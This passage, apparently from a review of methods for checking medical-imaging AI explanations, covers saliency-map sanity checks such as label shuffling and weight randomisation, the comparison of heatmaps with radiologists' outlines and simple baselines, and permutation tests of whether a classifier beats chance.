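and the model's score is the sum of all the outputs. These weights are arbitrary. Near a step from bright to dark, the gradient is:

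| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In the flat areas every unit is on, so each pixel's gradient is −2 + 1 + 2 = 1, whether the area is bright or dark. The two units at the step have negative z and switch off, which changes the gradient of the pixels around them. The map therefore marks the edge, although nobody trained the network to find edges. Adebayo and colleagues derived the general result for two-dimensional images.

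In a deeper network, the ordinary gradient reaches the first layer as a mixture of positive and negative values that depends on the weights of the layers above and can scramble the edge pattern. Guided backpropagation sets the negative values to zero at every such unit, so the signal reaching the first layer is never negative and the result stays closer to the example. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs its input. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which involves no model, and found that the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar.

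On a brain scan, guided backpropagation could therefore outline the sharp borders of the ventricles even after a coin-toss assignment of diagnoses.

### Randomising the weights instead of the labels

In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random numbers instead of retraining the model, then recomputed the heatmaps. They randomized either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. In the "cascading" version, they started at the output and worked back towards the image. With an Inception network and a photograph of a bird, the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed at any of the 17 stages, while the gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change.

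Papers often report weight randomization and label shuffling together, but the two tests check different things. Randomizing the weights removes everything the network has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same does not depend on training. A network trained on shuffled labels still learns about the images and fits its training labels almost perfectly, lacking only the link between image and diagnosis. Label shuffling is therefore the more relevant test for a claim about disease, and a method can pass weight randomization but fail label shuffling.

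Randomising a model's weights takes much less time than training it on shuffled labels. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) calls the label test extremely time-consuming, because a network needs long training and special settings to memorise random labels. Zhang and colleagues got networks to memorise random labels without special settings, but the test still requires training another network. Medical studies often run only the weight test, and on few images. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* (2026), for example, checked Grad-CAM on four chest X-rays per model.

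### Tests on medical images

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, ran both tests on the RSNA pneumonia data, a set of chest X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around possible pneumonia. Their Inception network had an AUROC of 0.98 before randomisation. They applied five methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, a smoothed version of integrated gradients, and XRAI, which scores whole regions. As well as Spearman's correlation, they used the Dice score to measure how well each heatmap matched the boxes:

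Dice = 2 × overlapping area / (area of map + area of box)

The label test measured the change in Dice after the network was retrained on randomly flipped labels. Grad-CAM was the most sensitive to both kinds of randomisation. The gradient, smoothed integrated gradients and XRAI did not degrade significantly in either test.

The result for the gradient contradicts Adebayo and colleagues, who found that the gradient map changed substantially. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Dice compares each map with the box, not with the original map, so if the original matched the boxes poorly, its score cannot fall much. Two completely different maps can also have the same Dice score. But Arun and colleagues also used rank correlation in their weight test and reached the same conclusion, so Dice cannot fully explain the disagreement.

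Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, repeated both tests on 739 photographs of the optic nerve, about half from eyes with glaucoma. They trained 20 networks (four designs, five times each) and applied nine explanation methods. They compared how each map's strongest pixels were distributed among six sectors of the optic disc and the background, rather than comparing maps pixel by pixel. For the label test, they switched the labels of half the training images, which is enough to make the labels uninformative when there are two classes.

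All nine methods passed the weight test, with correlations of at most about 0.25. In the label test, guided backpropagation and Score-CAM had median correlations around 0.5 or higher in two of the four network designs, and guided backpropagation reached 0.75. Score-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that masks parts of the image instead of using gradients. Sigut and colleagues dropped both methods. All their networks started from weights trained on everyday photographs, so the real-label and shuffled-label networks probably shared many early filters. Random weights would have erased those filters, which may be why the problem didn't show up in the weight test.

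Low correlations are harder to interpret, because retraining alone can change a heatmap. When Sigut and colleagues compared properly trained networks of the same design, the median correlations for the remaining methods were generally between 0 and 0.25 in two of the designs. A similarly low correlation after label shuffling would therefore be almost no evidence that the heatmaps depend on the labels.

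The random starting weights also matter more when the labels are random. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same random labels from different starting weights. Their predictions matched almost perfectly on the training images but were confident and conflicting on new ones. Networks trained on real labels differed much less on new images. So researchers who run the label test should also train a second network on the real labels from new starting weights. If its maps differ from those of the first real-label network as much as the shuffled-label maps do, the test has not shown any effect of the labels.

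Guided backpropagation did well on functional MRI data. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, trained networks to recognise from these scans what people were doing or feeling, such as moving a hand or looking at faces. They measured the similarity of maps by mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships. Guided backpropagation and the gradient were in the group that performed best overall in the two tests, ahead of the group that includes integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. A method that fails on digits and eye photographs can evidently pass on brain activity, so researchers have to run the test on their own data instead of relying on earlier papers.

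### Objections

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail the test. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a map should highlight it whether or not the network is trained. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map was known and an untrained network would not produce it. For one task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit pictures, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both were 99% accurate. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps looked different from those of a random network. The ordinary gradient also passed. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

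Their experiments concern random weights, but the argument is at least as strong for shuffled labels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states that a network trained on random labels should not produce maps that highlight the parts of the image that distinguish the original classes. This seems wrong for digits. To memorise a random label for each picture, the network has to tell the pictures apart, which it can do only by their strokes, so a faithful map should highlight the strokes.

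If a team retrains a model on shuffled diagnoses and the heatmaps look the same, they cannot show that the original model learned anything about the disease, whether the method or the task is responsible. Yona and Greenfeld's result is a good reason not to ban guided backpropagation everywhere, but it does not justify trusting the method on a dataset where it fails this test.

Binder and colleagues object to the similarity scores. A common one is SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares two maps patch by patch. One of its factors is

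(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Random noise has no covariance with anything, so this factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that produced random numbers would get an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, so part of their success may come from the noise. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, despite its poor score under weight randomisation, clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the model's output.

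Their other objection is that a faithful map can look similar before and after cascading randomisation. Write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g the upper ones. If φ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must give that pixel a low score before and after g is randomised. Some networks also have connections that bypass a layer. Randomising that layer changes the output only a little, so a faithful map should also change only a little.

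This second objection does not apply directly to label shuffling, since the whole network is retrained. A similar problem can still arise because the early layers learn image patterns whatever the labels are. The objection about noise applies fully to both tests.

*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (2026) addressed some of these problems by using the correlation between maps of different images as a reference level and recording whether randomisation changed the model's prediction. For LeGrad, a method for transformers, randomising the last block changed the predicted class in between a third and two thirds of the images, yet the maps still correlated above 0.93 with the originals. Binder and colleagues' defence of stable maps does not apply here, because the output had changed.

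In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the weight test. They recommend randomising the layers in order, starting with those nearest the image, or randomising the whole network at once, so that no trained layers remain below the randomised ones. Before comparing explanations, they averaged each one over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to reduce noise. The gradient methods then scored worse, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, while guided backpropagation barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods only narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another. Noise that averaging can remove therefore accounts for a small part of the difference between methods.

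Their other version does not compare maps at all. It measures how much more disordered the explanation becomes when the entire network is random:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

A map's entropy is high when its scores are spread evenly over many values. None of the ten methods produced maps with entropy as high as a random map's, and no method was consistently the best across datasets and networks.

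These repairs make the tests fairer, but passing them still does not prove that a map is correct. Random numbers still pass a comparison of maps, and looking at a map is not enough to show whether it is correct. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that a person who sees an unexpected heatmap cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

Suppose the hippocampus stands out in several networks trained on the real Alzheimer's labels, and in none of those trained on shuffled labels. Anatomy alone then did not produce the map, and the labels affected it. But the labels would also affect the map if the patients had held their heads in the scanner at a slightly different angle from the other participants, or if the network had memorised each of the 1,104 real diagnoses.

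## Does agreement with radiologists or known anatomy validate a heatmap?

Researchers often defend a heatmap by showing that it highlights the expected place, such as the cloudy part of the lung for a pneumonia classifier or the hippocampus for an Alzheimer's classifier. This check is retrospective because it compares the map with what they already knew about the patients or the disease. Some researchers measure the agreement, while others just look at a few examples. Either way, the result means little until they know how well a map made without any information about the diagnosis would match the same regions.

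### Measuring the overlap

Suppose a radiologist outlines a lesion of 100 pixels. A heatmap, cut off at some brightness, highlights 300 pixels, and 80 of them lie inside the outline. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared area by the area that either one covers:

IoU = 80 / (100 + 300 − 80) = 0.25

The Dice score for the same map is 2 × 80 / (100 + 300) = 0.4. Dice and IoU always rank maps in the same order, because Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

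Both scores change with the cut-off. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) uses every cut-off. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, here 80/300 = 0.27. Recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights, here 80/100 = 0.8. The curve plots precision against recall at all cut-offs, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect map. A map of random numbers scores about the same as the lesion's share of the image, so 0.02 if the lesion covers 2% of it. The AUROC is less useful here because most pixels lie far from any lesion, and even a crude map can classify them correctly.

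Radiologists disagree about where a hazy finding ends, so a fair comparison needs a second group of radiologists who outline the same images independently. On chest X-rays with ten kinds of finding, seven common heatmap methods all did worse overall than this second group. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, and its outlines beat the radiologists' for two findings. It fell furthest behind on small findings with complicated shapes, probably because its maps start as a coarse grid.

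### A fixed mask beats most heatmaps

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight heatmap methods on two sets of chest X-rays. One set had 10,675 images, with outlines of any pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). The other, the RSNA pneumonia data, had 14,863 images, with boxes that experts drew around signs of pneumonia. The classifiers were trained only on whether each image showed the disease, not where it was. The researchers compared the heatmaps of test images with the outlines and boxes.

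For a high standard, they trained other networks directly on the locations, using a U-Net for the outlines and a RetinaNet for the boxes. For a low standard, they averaged all the outlines or boxes from the training and validation sets into a single mask and used it for every test patient.

| Map | AUPRC, pneumothorax | AUPRC, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
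| Average mask, identical for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that significantly beat the average mask on either dataset. The mask contains no information about the individual patient, but it reached 63% of XRAI's score for pneumothorax and 90% for pneumonia because these conditions tend to appear in the same parts of the chest. A pneumonia heatmap with an AUPRC of 0.4 scores lower than the average mask, though 0.4 may look respectable on its own.

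Arun and colleagues also computed heatmaps from networks with random weights. For pneumonia, training improved the match with the boxes for only four of the eight methods. It made no significant difference for integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. For SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients, the random network's maps matched the boxes better than the trained network's. For the four methods that training did not improve, a good match would be no evidence that the network had learned anything.

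XRAI had the best agreement with radiologists but failed the weight randomisation test on both datasets, as it had in the team's other study. Its region-based maps follow visible structures, which may explain both the agreement and the failure.

The team then trained the same network design twice and used SSIM to measure how similar the two heatmaps of each X-ray were. For pneumothorax, the average ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, while two U-Nets reached 0.976. For pneumonia, it ranged from 0.270 to 0.836, compared with 0.802 for two RetinaNets. Heatmaps from two different designs were usually even less similar. A good match with a radiologist's outline may therefore depend partly on which training run the researchers used. Repeatability would also be weak evidence of validity, because the average mask is perfectly repeatable.

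None of the eight methods passed every test, and Arun and colleagues recommend using a detection or segmentation network when the goal is to locate disease. This is good advice, but a U-Net's outline does not explain why a separate classifier gave a patient a high score.

### Alzheimer's heatmaps and published disease regions

Alzheimer's disease has no simple outline on an MRI scan, so researchers compare heatmaps with regions that earlier studies found to be affected. In *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022) combined 77 studies with 3,817 participants into one map of brain shrinkage. They trained a network on scans of 250 patients and 252 controls from a separate archive, and it classified 87% of people correctly in cross-validation. For each of three heatmap methods, they averaged the heatmaps of all 502 people and compared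 the average with the shrinkage map.

Integrated gradients had the highest Dice score, 0.550. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, scored 0.540, layer-wise relevance propagation 0.502, and the weights of a linear model 0.479. A Dice score of 0.550 corresponds to an IoU of 0.38, meaning that the two regions overlapped in 38% of the total area they covered.

Each of these scores is the best of 850 attempts. Wang and colleagues tried 17 levels of smoothing and 50 cut-offs for every map, because they did not know how much smoothing the published studies contained. All methods had the same number of attempts, so the ranking may still be fair, but the search makes every score look better. Any map can gain from it. If the disease regions occupy a share q of the brain, highlighting the entire brain gives

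Dice = 2q / (1 + q)

This is 0.18 when q is 0.1 and 0.33 when q is 0.2. A search that includes very low cut-offs will always reach at least roughly this score, however bad the map is. Wang and colleagues had also removed white matter and ventricles from the scans before training, which left fewer places where a map could be wrong.

The linear model is a weak baseline for this purpose because it had also learned from the diagnoses. An average brain or an edge filter would be more informative. A smoothed average of everyone's grey matter is brightest where grey matter is thick, including around the hippocampus. An edge filter would mark the border between the hippocampus and the neighbouring ventricle. Both would probably overlap with the published regions more than a random map would, but measuring how much would require running them through the same 850 combinations. The average heatmap of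 networks trained on shuffled labels would be an even better baseline, because it would include what the method and anatomy produce without a real diagnosis.

Simple baselines are also useful when researchers measure something other than overlap. In a test on chest X-rays, *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* used heatmaps to choose which parts of each image to keep, and recorded the classifier's prediction score as the fraction kept grew. The area under the score curve was 0.683 for a random mask but only 0.610 for XRAI and 0.594 for Grad-CAM, although their heatmaps looked more focused. The paper treats this as a reason to be cautious about the measure, but it is also a reason to be cautious about judging heatmaps by how focused they look.

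In another test, Wang and colleagues made 10,000 images from the scans of 250 healthy people and artificially brightened the hippocampus in half of the images. They therefore knew what distinguished the two groups, unlike in the comparison with published studies. The three heatmap methods reached Dice scores between 0.763 and 0.804 for the hippocampus, and the linear model reached 0.744. But artificial brightening is not much like Alzheimer's disease, so a method that detects it may still fail on real changes.

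### Brain scans with a known signal

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, left the scans unaltered and changed what the network had to predict. They used MRI scans from about 45,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. A network asked for the volume of the hippocampus could estimate it from the ventricles or from overall brain size, and then nobody would know where a correct heatmap should be bright. The researchers therefore constructed a target that depends on the hippocampus alone:

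1. Collect measurements of the other regions and find the main patterns in which they vary together, for example because of head size or ageing.
2. Work out how much of each person's hippocampal volume these patterns predict.
3. Subtract that part and train a network to predict the remainder from the scan.

To check the result, they blanked out the hippocampus and retrained the network. R², the share of variation the network could predict, fell from 0.72 to 0.04. They built ten such targets, and R² fell to nearly zero for all except the brain stem, where it fell only from 0.77 to 0.31.

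The researchers counted a target as found if it was among the three highest-scoring regions of the heatmap. They counted a false alarm if the map was brighter somewhere more than 2 cm away than at 99% of the points in or near the target. Results for six targets, as shares of scans, were:

| Target | Found by Grad-CAM | Found by SmoothGrad | False alarms, four versions of layer-wise relevance propagation | False alarms, SmoothGrad |
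|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.41–0.72 | 0.00 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.00 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.26–0.48 | 0.01 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.04 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.63–0.86 | 0.22 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.02 |

Grad-CAM missed the hippocampus in 94% of scans, although the network needed that region to do its task. Siegel and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM works best for large objects that a network assembles from simpler parts, such as a dog in a photograph, and that its coarse maps miss small or subtle differences in brain tissue. Using an earlier, finer layer raised the figure for the hippocampus to 0.65 but left the putamen and the insular gyrus at zero.

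Layer-wise relevance propagation had the opposite problem, spreading high scores well beyond the target. The four versions use rules that other researchers had tuned on photographs. Siegel and colleagues think these rules favour sharp changes in brightness, such as the borders of the ventricles and the brain stem. Enlarged ventricles are an expected sign of Alzheimer's disease, so a method that tends to highlight ventricles in any task would produce heatmaps that match the medical literature whether or not the network used the ventricles.

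SmoothGrad also did best on more realistic tasks, including predicting the amount of white matter damage, for which the researchers had a separate outline of each person's damage. But it was among the worst methods in Arun and colleagues' chest X-ray tests, so success on brain MRI does not guarantee success on other types of image. Siegel and colleagues found a similar reversal on photographs, where Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation scored well and SmoothGrad scored less well. They attribute this to the difference between photographs and brain scans. However, the tests also differed, because "correct" for photographs meant inside the object's outline, and nobody had checked that the network used only the object.

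The false alarms are also less clearly errors than the missed targets. The remainder in step 3 describes the hippocampus relative to the rest of the brain, so a network may need other regions to calculate it. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a useful map should concentrate on the region directly related to the target. Their blanking test shows that the other regions are not enough on their own, but the network might still use them when the hippocampus is visible. Some of the bright areas outside the target might therefore be faithful, although Grad-CAM's failure to highlight the target itself would still be an error.

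### The right place for the wrong reason

In most medical studies, researchers do not know which parts of the image the model uses. If a heatmap misses the radiologist's outline, the method may have failed, or the model may be relying on something outside the outline. This can be a legitimate sign of disease. For example, a large pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) can push the heart towards the other side of the chest. The model may also be using a shortcut. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. Much of the tube may lie outside the outline, so a faithful heatmap of a model that recognises tubes would get a low score.

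A heatmap that matches the outline is just as ambiguous. Part of the tube may run through the pneumothorax, so the heatmap could overlap with the outline even though the model is responding to the tube. The explanation method may also favour high-contrast structures that happen to be in the right place, or highlight areas large enough to cover both the lesion and much of the surrounding image.

How much a match should change anyone's mind depends on how often it would happen anyway. Suppose 80% of classifiers that rely on the pneumonia itself have heatmaps that mostly fall inside the boxes, but so do 60% of classifiers that rely on something else. For someone who starts with even odds, a match raises the probability that the classifier relies on the pneumonia to

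0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 57%

If only 10% of the other classifiers had such heatmaps, the same match would raise the probability to 89%. Good baselines help researchers estimate how many of the other classifiers would have such heatmaps. Without them, even a large overlap may be very weak evidence.

Lago and colleagues measured plausibility and faithfulness separately on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a single lesion whose exact position was known. They compared Eigen CAM, which displays the main pattern in a network's internal images, with Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the network to see how the output changes. Ablation CAM matched the lesions better and scored higher on faithfulness when they randomised layers or covered the brightest part of the map. Both methods' maps changed when the X-ray dose was reduced or the image was rotated, even where the detector's accuracy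 stayed stable. The framework's fourth criterion, usefulness, requires a study with clinicians, and none of the four criteria has a pass mark.

The same method did best on both plausibility and faithfulness here, but the two can conflict when a model relies on a shortcut. Lago and colleagues recommend testing plausibility before faithfulness and giving clinicians only the methods that do well on both. With real images, this order could eliminate a method for correctly exposing a shortcut.

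### Explaining a heatmap after seeing it

People's knowledge of medicine makes it easy to find a reason for almost any heatmap. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) applies a theory of how people make sense of events in organisations. It draws on hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome tend to pick the most plausible story about what caused it. In the paper's example, a radiologist receives a COVID-19 prediction with a heatmap that highlights relevant parts of the lungs, but also the X-ray's left and right markers, which happened to correlate with the diagnosis in the training data. A radiologist who sees the map immediately can easily build a story around the lungs and overlook the markers. The example was not tested in an experiment, but it fits the paper's more general claim that people who have a plausible explanation rarely look for a more accurate one.

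Researchers who write papers about heatmaps face the same temptation. Wang and colleagues combined 77 studies that reported 773 affected locations in the brain, so someone who sees the heatmap first can probably find a citation for most bright regions. If the literature supports 10 of 15 regions, a random pick of three will include at least two supported regions 76% of the time.

In a study by Siegel and colleagues, different explanation methods produced opposite heatmaps that could each be plausibly explained. They trained a network to estimate people's age from brain scans and applied it to 142 patients with multiple sclerosis and matched controls. According to layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, the area around the ventricles contributed more to the estimated age in patients than in controls. This would make sense if the network treated damage from the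 disease as a sign of ageing. According to SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and gradient times input, the same area contributed less in patients. This would make sense if the network had learned to discount the damage, perhaps because the training data included undiagnosed patients. A researcher who used only one of these methods could have published either explanation, depending on the method, and could not have told from the heatmap that other methods gave the opposite result.

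Radiologists can reduce hindsight bias by writing down their reading, and the regions they expect a sound model to use, before they open the heatmap. Researchers can also set in advance the list of regions, the cut-off and the score that a trivial map must not reach. A bright spot outside the list then counts against the claim, even if somebody later finds a paper that explains it.

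## How does a permutation test show whether a model has learned anything?

If a model cannot predict diagnoses better than chance, its heatmaps and importance rankings are not evidence about the disease. Whether an accuracy of 60% on new people is better than chance depends mostly on how many people were tested. Researchers can check with a permutation test. They shuffle the labels many times, as in the heatmap experiments, but compare the model's scores instead of its heatmaps. The scores from the shuffled labels form the null distribution, the spread of results to expect if the images and labels were unrelated.

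### The procedure

Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, applied the test to classifiers of brain scans. With a small correction to the last step, it works as follows:

1. Train the model with the real labels and record its score on held-out cases, such as its accuracy or AUROC.
2. Shuffle the labels among the cases.
3. Repeat the whole analysis with the shuffled labels, including feature selection and tuning, and store the new score.
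4. Do steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as good as the real one) / (B + 1).

Shuffling the labels doesn't change the number of patients or controls, so the shuffled scores reflect any imbalance between the groups without adjustment. If 80% of the people are controls, a model that always answers "control" is 80% accurate on both the real and the shuffled labels.

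Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Suppose the team with 100 lung nodules, 1,000 features and coin-toss diagnoses picks the 50 best features using all the patients before cross-validation. Its accuracy will be far above 50%. If the team keeps the same 50 features for every shuffling, the shuffled scores will be close to 50%, because those features fit only the original labels. The p-value will then be tiny even though the diagnoses are random. If the team selects features again for each shuffling, the shuffled scores will be as inflated as the original one, so the p-value will be valid, although the accuracy will still be much too high.

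When researchers try several methods and report the best, they also have to run all of those methods on every shuffling of the labels and compare their result with the best score from each shuffling. The best of many methods can score well by chance, especially when there is little data. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, took recordings of one person's brain activity while the person looked at faces and places, and swapped the two labels in every second session so that nothing could predict them. He then ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. The best combination was 52% accurate with all 12 sessions, 57% with six and 71% with four.

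Retraining the model for every shuffling takes a lot of computation. Golland and Fischl used 10,000 shufflings with 1,000 rounds of training and testing in each, which makes ten million models for a single setting. Their models were linear and quick to train. For a neural network that takes an hour to train, even 999 shufflings would take six weeks on one machine. If the team has a separate test set, it can keep the trained model and shuffle only the test labels, which takes seconds. This tests whether that model's predictions are associated with the diagnoses, rather than whether the whole procedure can learn from such data. It is valid only if the test cases had no part in building the model.

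### Why the formula adds one

If the labels have nothing to do with the images, the real labelling is just one more random labelling. With 999 shufflings there are 1,000 scores, including the real one, which is equally likely to have any rank. Ignoring ties, the probability that it is in the top 25 is 25/1,000. The ones added in the p-value formula count the real labelling among the 1,000. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the false positive rate is then exactly right for suitable thresholds.

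Many researchers leave out the ones and divide the number of good shuffled scores by B. This can give p = 0, which makes no sense, because the real labelling is always one of the possible labellings. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculated the damage. With a threshold of α, the false positive rate becomes

(⌊Bα⌋ + 1) / (B + 1)

where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. For 20 shufflings and a threshold of 0.05, the rate is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double what it should be. For 1,000 shufflings it is 5.1%, which hardly matters for one model. Golland and Fischl also left out the ones, but with 10,000 shufflings this changed their p-values by at most 0.0001.

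The error is serious when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene differed between the groups, about 30 would get p = 0 and would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing.

In very small studies, the number of possible labellings also limits how low the p-value can be. With three patients and three controls, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot be below 1/20 however well the model performs.

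### An example with sixty people

Suppose a trained Alzheimer's model classifies 60 new people, 30 patients and 30 controls, and gets 36 right. If it were guessing, each answer would be like a coin toss, and the probability of at least k correct answers would be

P(k or more) = [C(60, k) + C(60, k+1) + … + C(60, 60)] / 2⁶⁰

The p-value is 0.078 for 36 correct answers, 0.046 for 37, and 0.026 for 38. At the usual threshold of 0.05, going from 36 to 37 correct answers makes the result significant.

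Shuffling the 60 test labels gives slightly different figures because every shuffle keeps 30 of each label. If the model also classifies 30 people as patients, p is 0.098 for 36 correct answers and 0.035 for 38.

Now suppose these 60 people are all the team has. It uses 10-fold cross-validation: it divides them into ten groups, trains on nine groups, tests on the tenth, and rotates until every group has been the test group once. In total, 38 of the 60 predictions are right. The team shuffles the labels 999 times and repeats the cross-validation each time, and 24 of the shufflings give 38 or more correct answers. Then

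p = (1 + 24) / (999 + 1) = 0.025

Another 999 shufflings would give a slightly different p-value, usually between 0.015 and 0.035. With 9,999 shufflings, the range would narrow to about 0.022 to 0.028, which is worth the extra computing time if the result is close to the threshold.

### Cross-validated predictions are not coin tosses

The p-value of 0.025 is close to the coin-toss figure of 0.026, but the two can differ with cross-validation because the 60 predictions are not independent. Any two of the ten models share eight ninths of their training cases, and one unusual patient can shift nine of the models in the same direction, changing many predictions at once.

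An extreme example is a model that ignores the images and always predicts the more common label in its training data. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the team trains on 59 people and tests on the remaining one. When that person is a patient, the training data contain 29 patients and 30 controls, so the model predicts "control". For the same reason, it predicts "patient" for every control. It gets all 60 people wrong, which guessing by coin toss would do about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A permutation test correctly gives p = 1, because the model also scores zero on every shuffling of the labels.

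For realistic models the discrepancy is smaller, and the evidence on its size is mixed. Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2013), in *On the Statistical Assessment of Small Sample Classification*, found that cross-validated scores on random data did not follow the coin-toss distribution. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, compared coin-toss and permutation thresholds on random noise and found them reasonably close, with the permutation thresholds slightly stricter in small samples. A course by the US National Institute of Mental Health recommends a permutation test when cross-validation is used and the coin-toss calculation when it isn't. This seems sensible, because the permutation test puts the shuffled labels through the same cross-validation and so includes whatever dependence it creates.

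Repeating the cross-validation with new random groups makes the dependence worse if researchers count every prediction. Suppose the team repeats it ten times and gets 36 of 60 right each time. Counting these as 360 correct answers out of 600 gives a p-value below one in a million, but there are still only 60 people, and the p-value for 36 of 60 is 0.078. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* shows that the coin-toss calculation can understate or overstate significance in data without a real effect. With 15 independent test blocks, it found no significant results in 1,000 data sets, although about 50 would be expected by chance. When the researchers tested every block ten times and counted the repetitions, it greatly overstated significance.

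*MVPA permutation schemes* compares shuffling the labels of the whole data set before cross-validation with shuffling each group's labels separately. Shuffling all the labels first preserves more of the real data's structure and gives each person the same false label in training and testing.

### How far chance can go in small samples

Guessing between two equal groups is right 50% of the time on average, but accuracy in a single small study can be well above or below that. If each guess is random, accuracy across n people has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which is 11 percentage points for 20 people, 6.5 for 60 and 1.6 for 1,000.

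Combrisson and Jerbi made 100 data sets of pure noise, labelled the samples arbitrarily, and ran 10-fold cross-validation with three common classifiers. In small data sets, some accuracies reached 70% for two classes and 50% for four, although guessing averages 50% and 25%. Changing the number of folds or repeating the cross-validation up to 20 times made almost no difference, and leave-one-out was worse. They also tried real brain recordings from before a task began, when no classifier could predict what was coming. The accuracies were again well above 50% in some small samples.

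They published a table of accuracies that a study has to exceed. For two equal classes and p < 0.05, it implies the following minimum results:

| Cases tested | Correct answers needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 60 | 37 | 62% |
| 100 | 59 | 59% |
| 200 | 113 | 56.5% |
| 500 | 269 | 53.8% |

These figures assume independent predictions, so with cross-validation they are only a rough guide.

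If a model has learned nothing, its AUROC also varies by chance around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.075 for 30 patients and 30 controls. An AUROC of 0.65 is two standard deviations above 0.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.02, but an AUROC of 0.60 could easily be luck.

Golland and Fischl used real scans to show how the number of test cases affects the p-value. They measured the thickness of the cortex in 50 people with Alzheimer's-type dementia and 50 age-matched controls, and trained linear classifiers on 40 people at a time. Accuracy was about 70% however many people they tested, but the p-value was 0.17 with 10 test cases, 0.05 with 20 and 0.007 with 40. The probability that a fair coin lands heads at least 70% of the time is almost the same: 0.17 for 10 tosses, 0.06 for 20 and 0.008 for 40.

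Detecting a strong effect takes far fewer cases. In their other experiment, Golland and Fischl used a classifier to distinguish one person's brain responses to faces from responses to houses. When the classifier used only the parts of the cortex that had responded in a separate visual task, it was 100% accurate, and six test cases were enough to reach p < 0.02.

A significant accuracy can still be a poor estimate of how well the model will do on new people. Varoquaux compared cross-validated accuracy with accuracy on large amounts of new data, and suggests these margins of error for two-class problems:

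| Sample size | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of error, percentage points | ±15 | ±10 | ±6 | ±3 |

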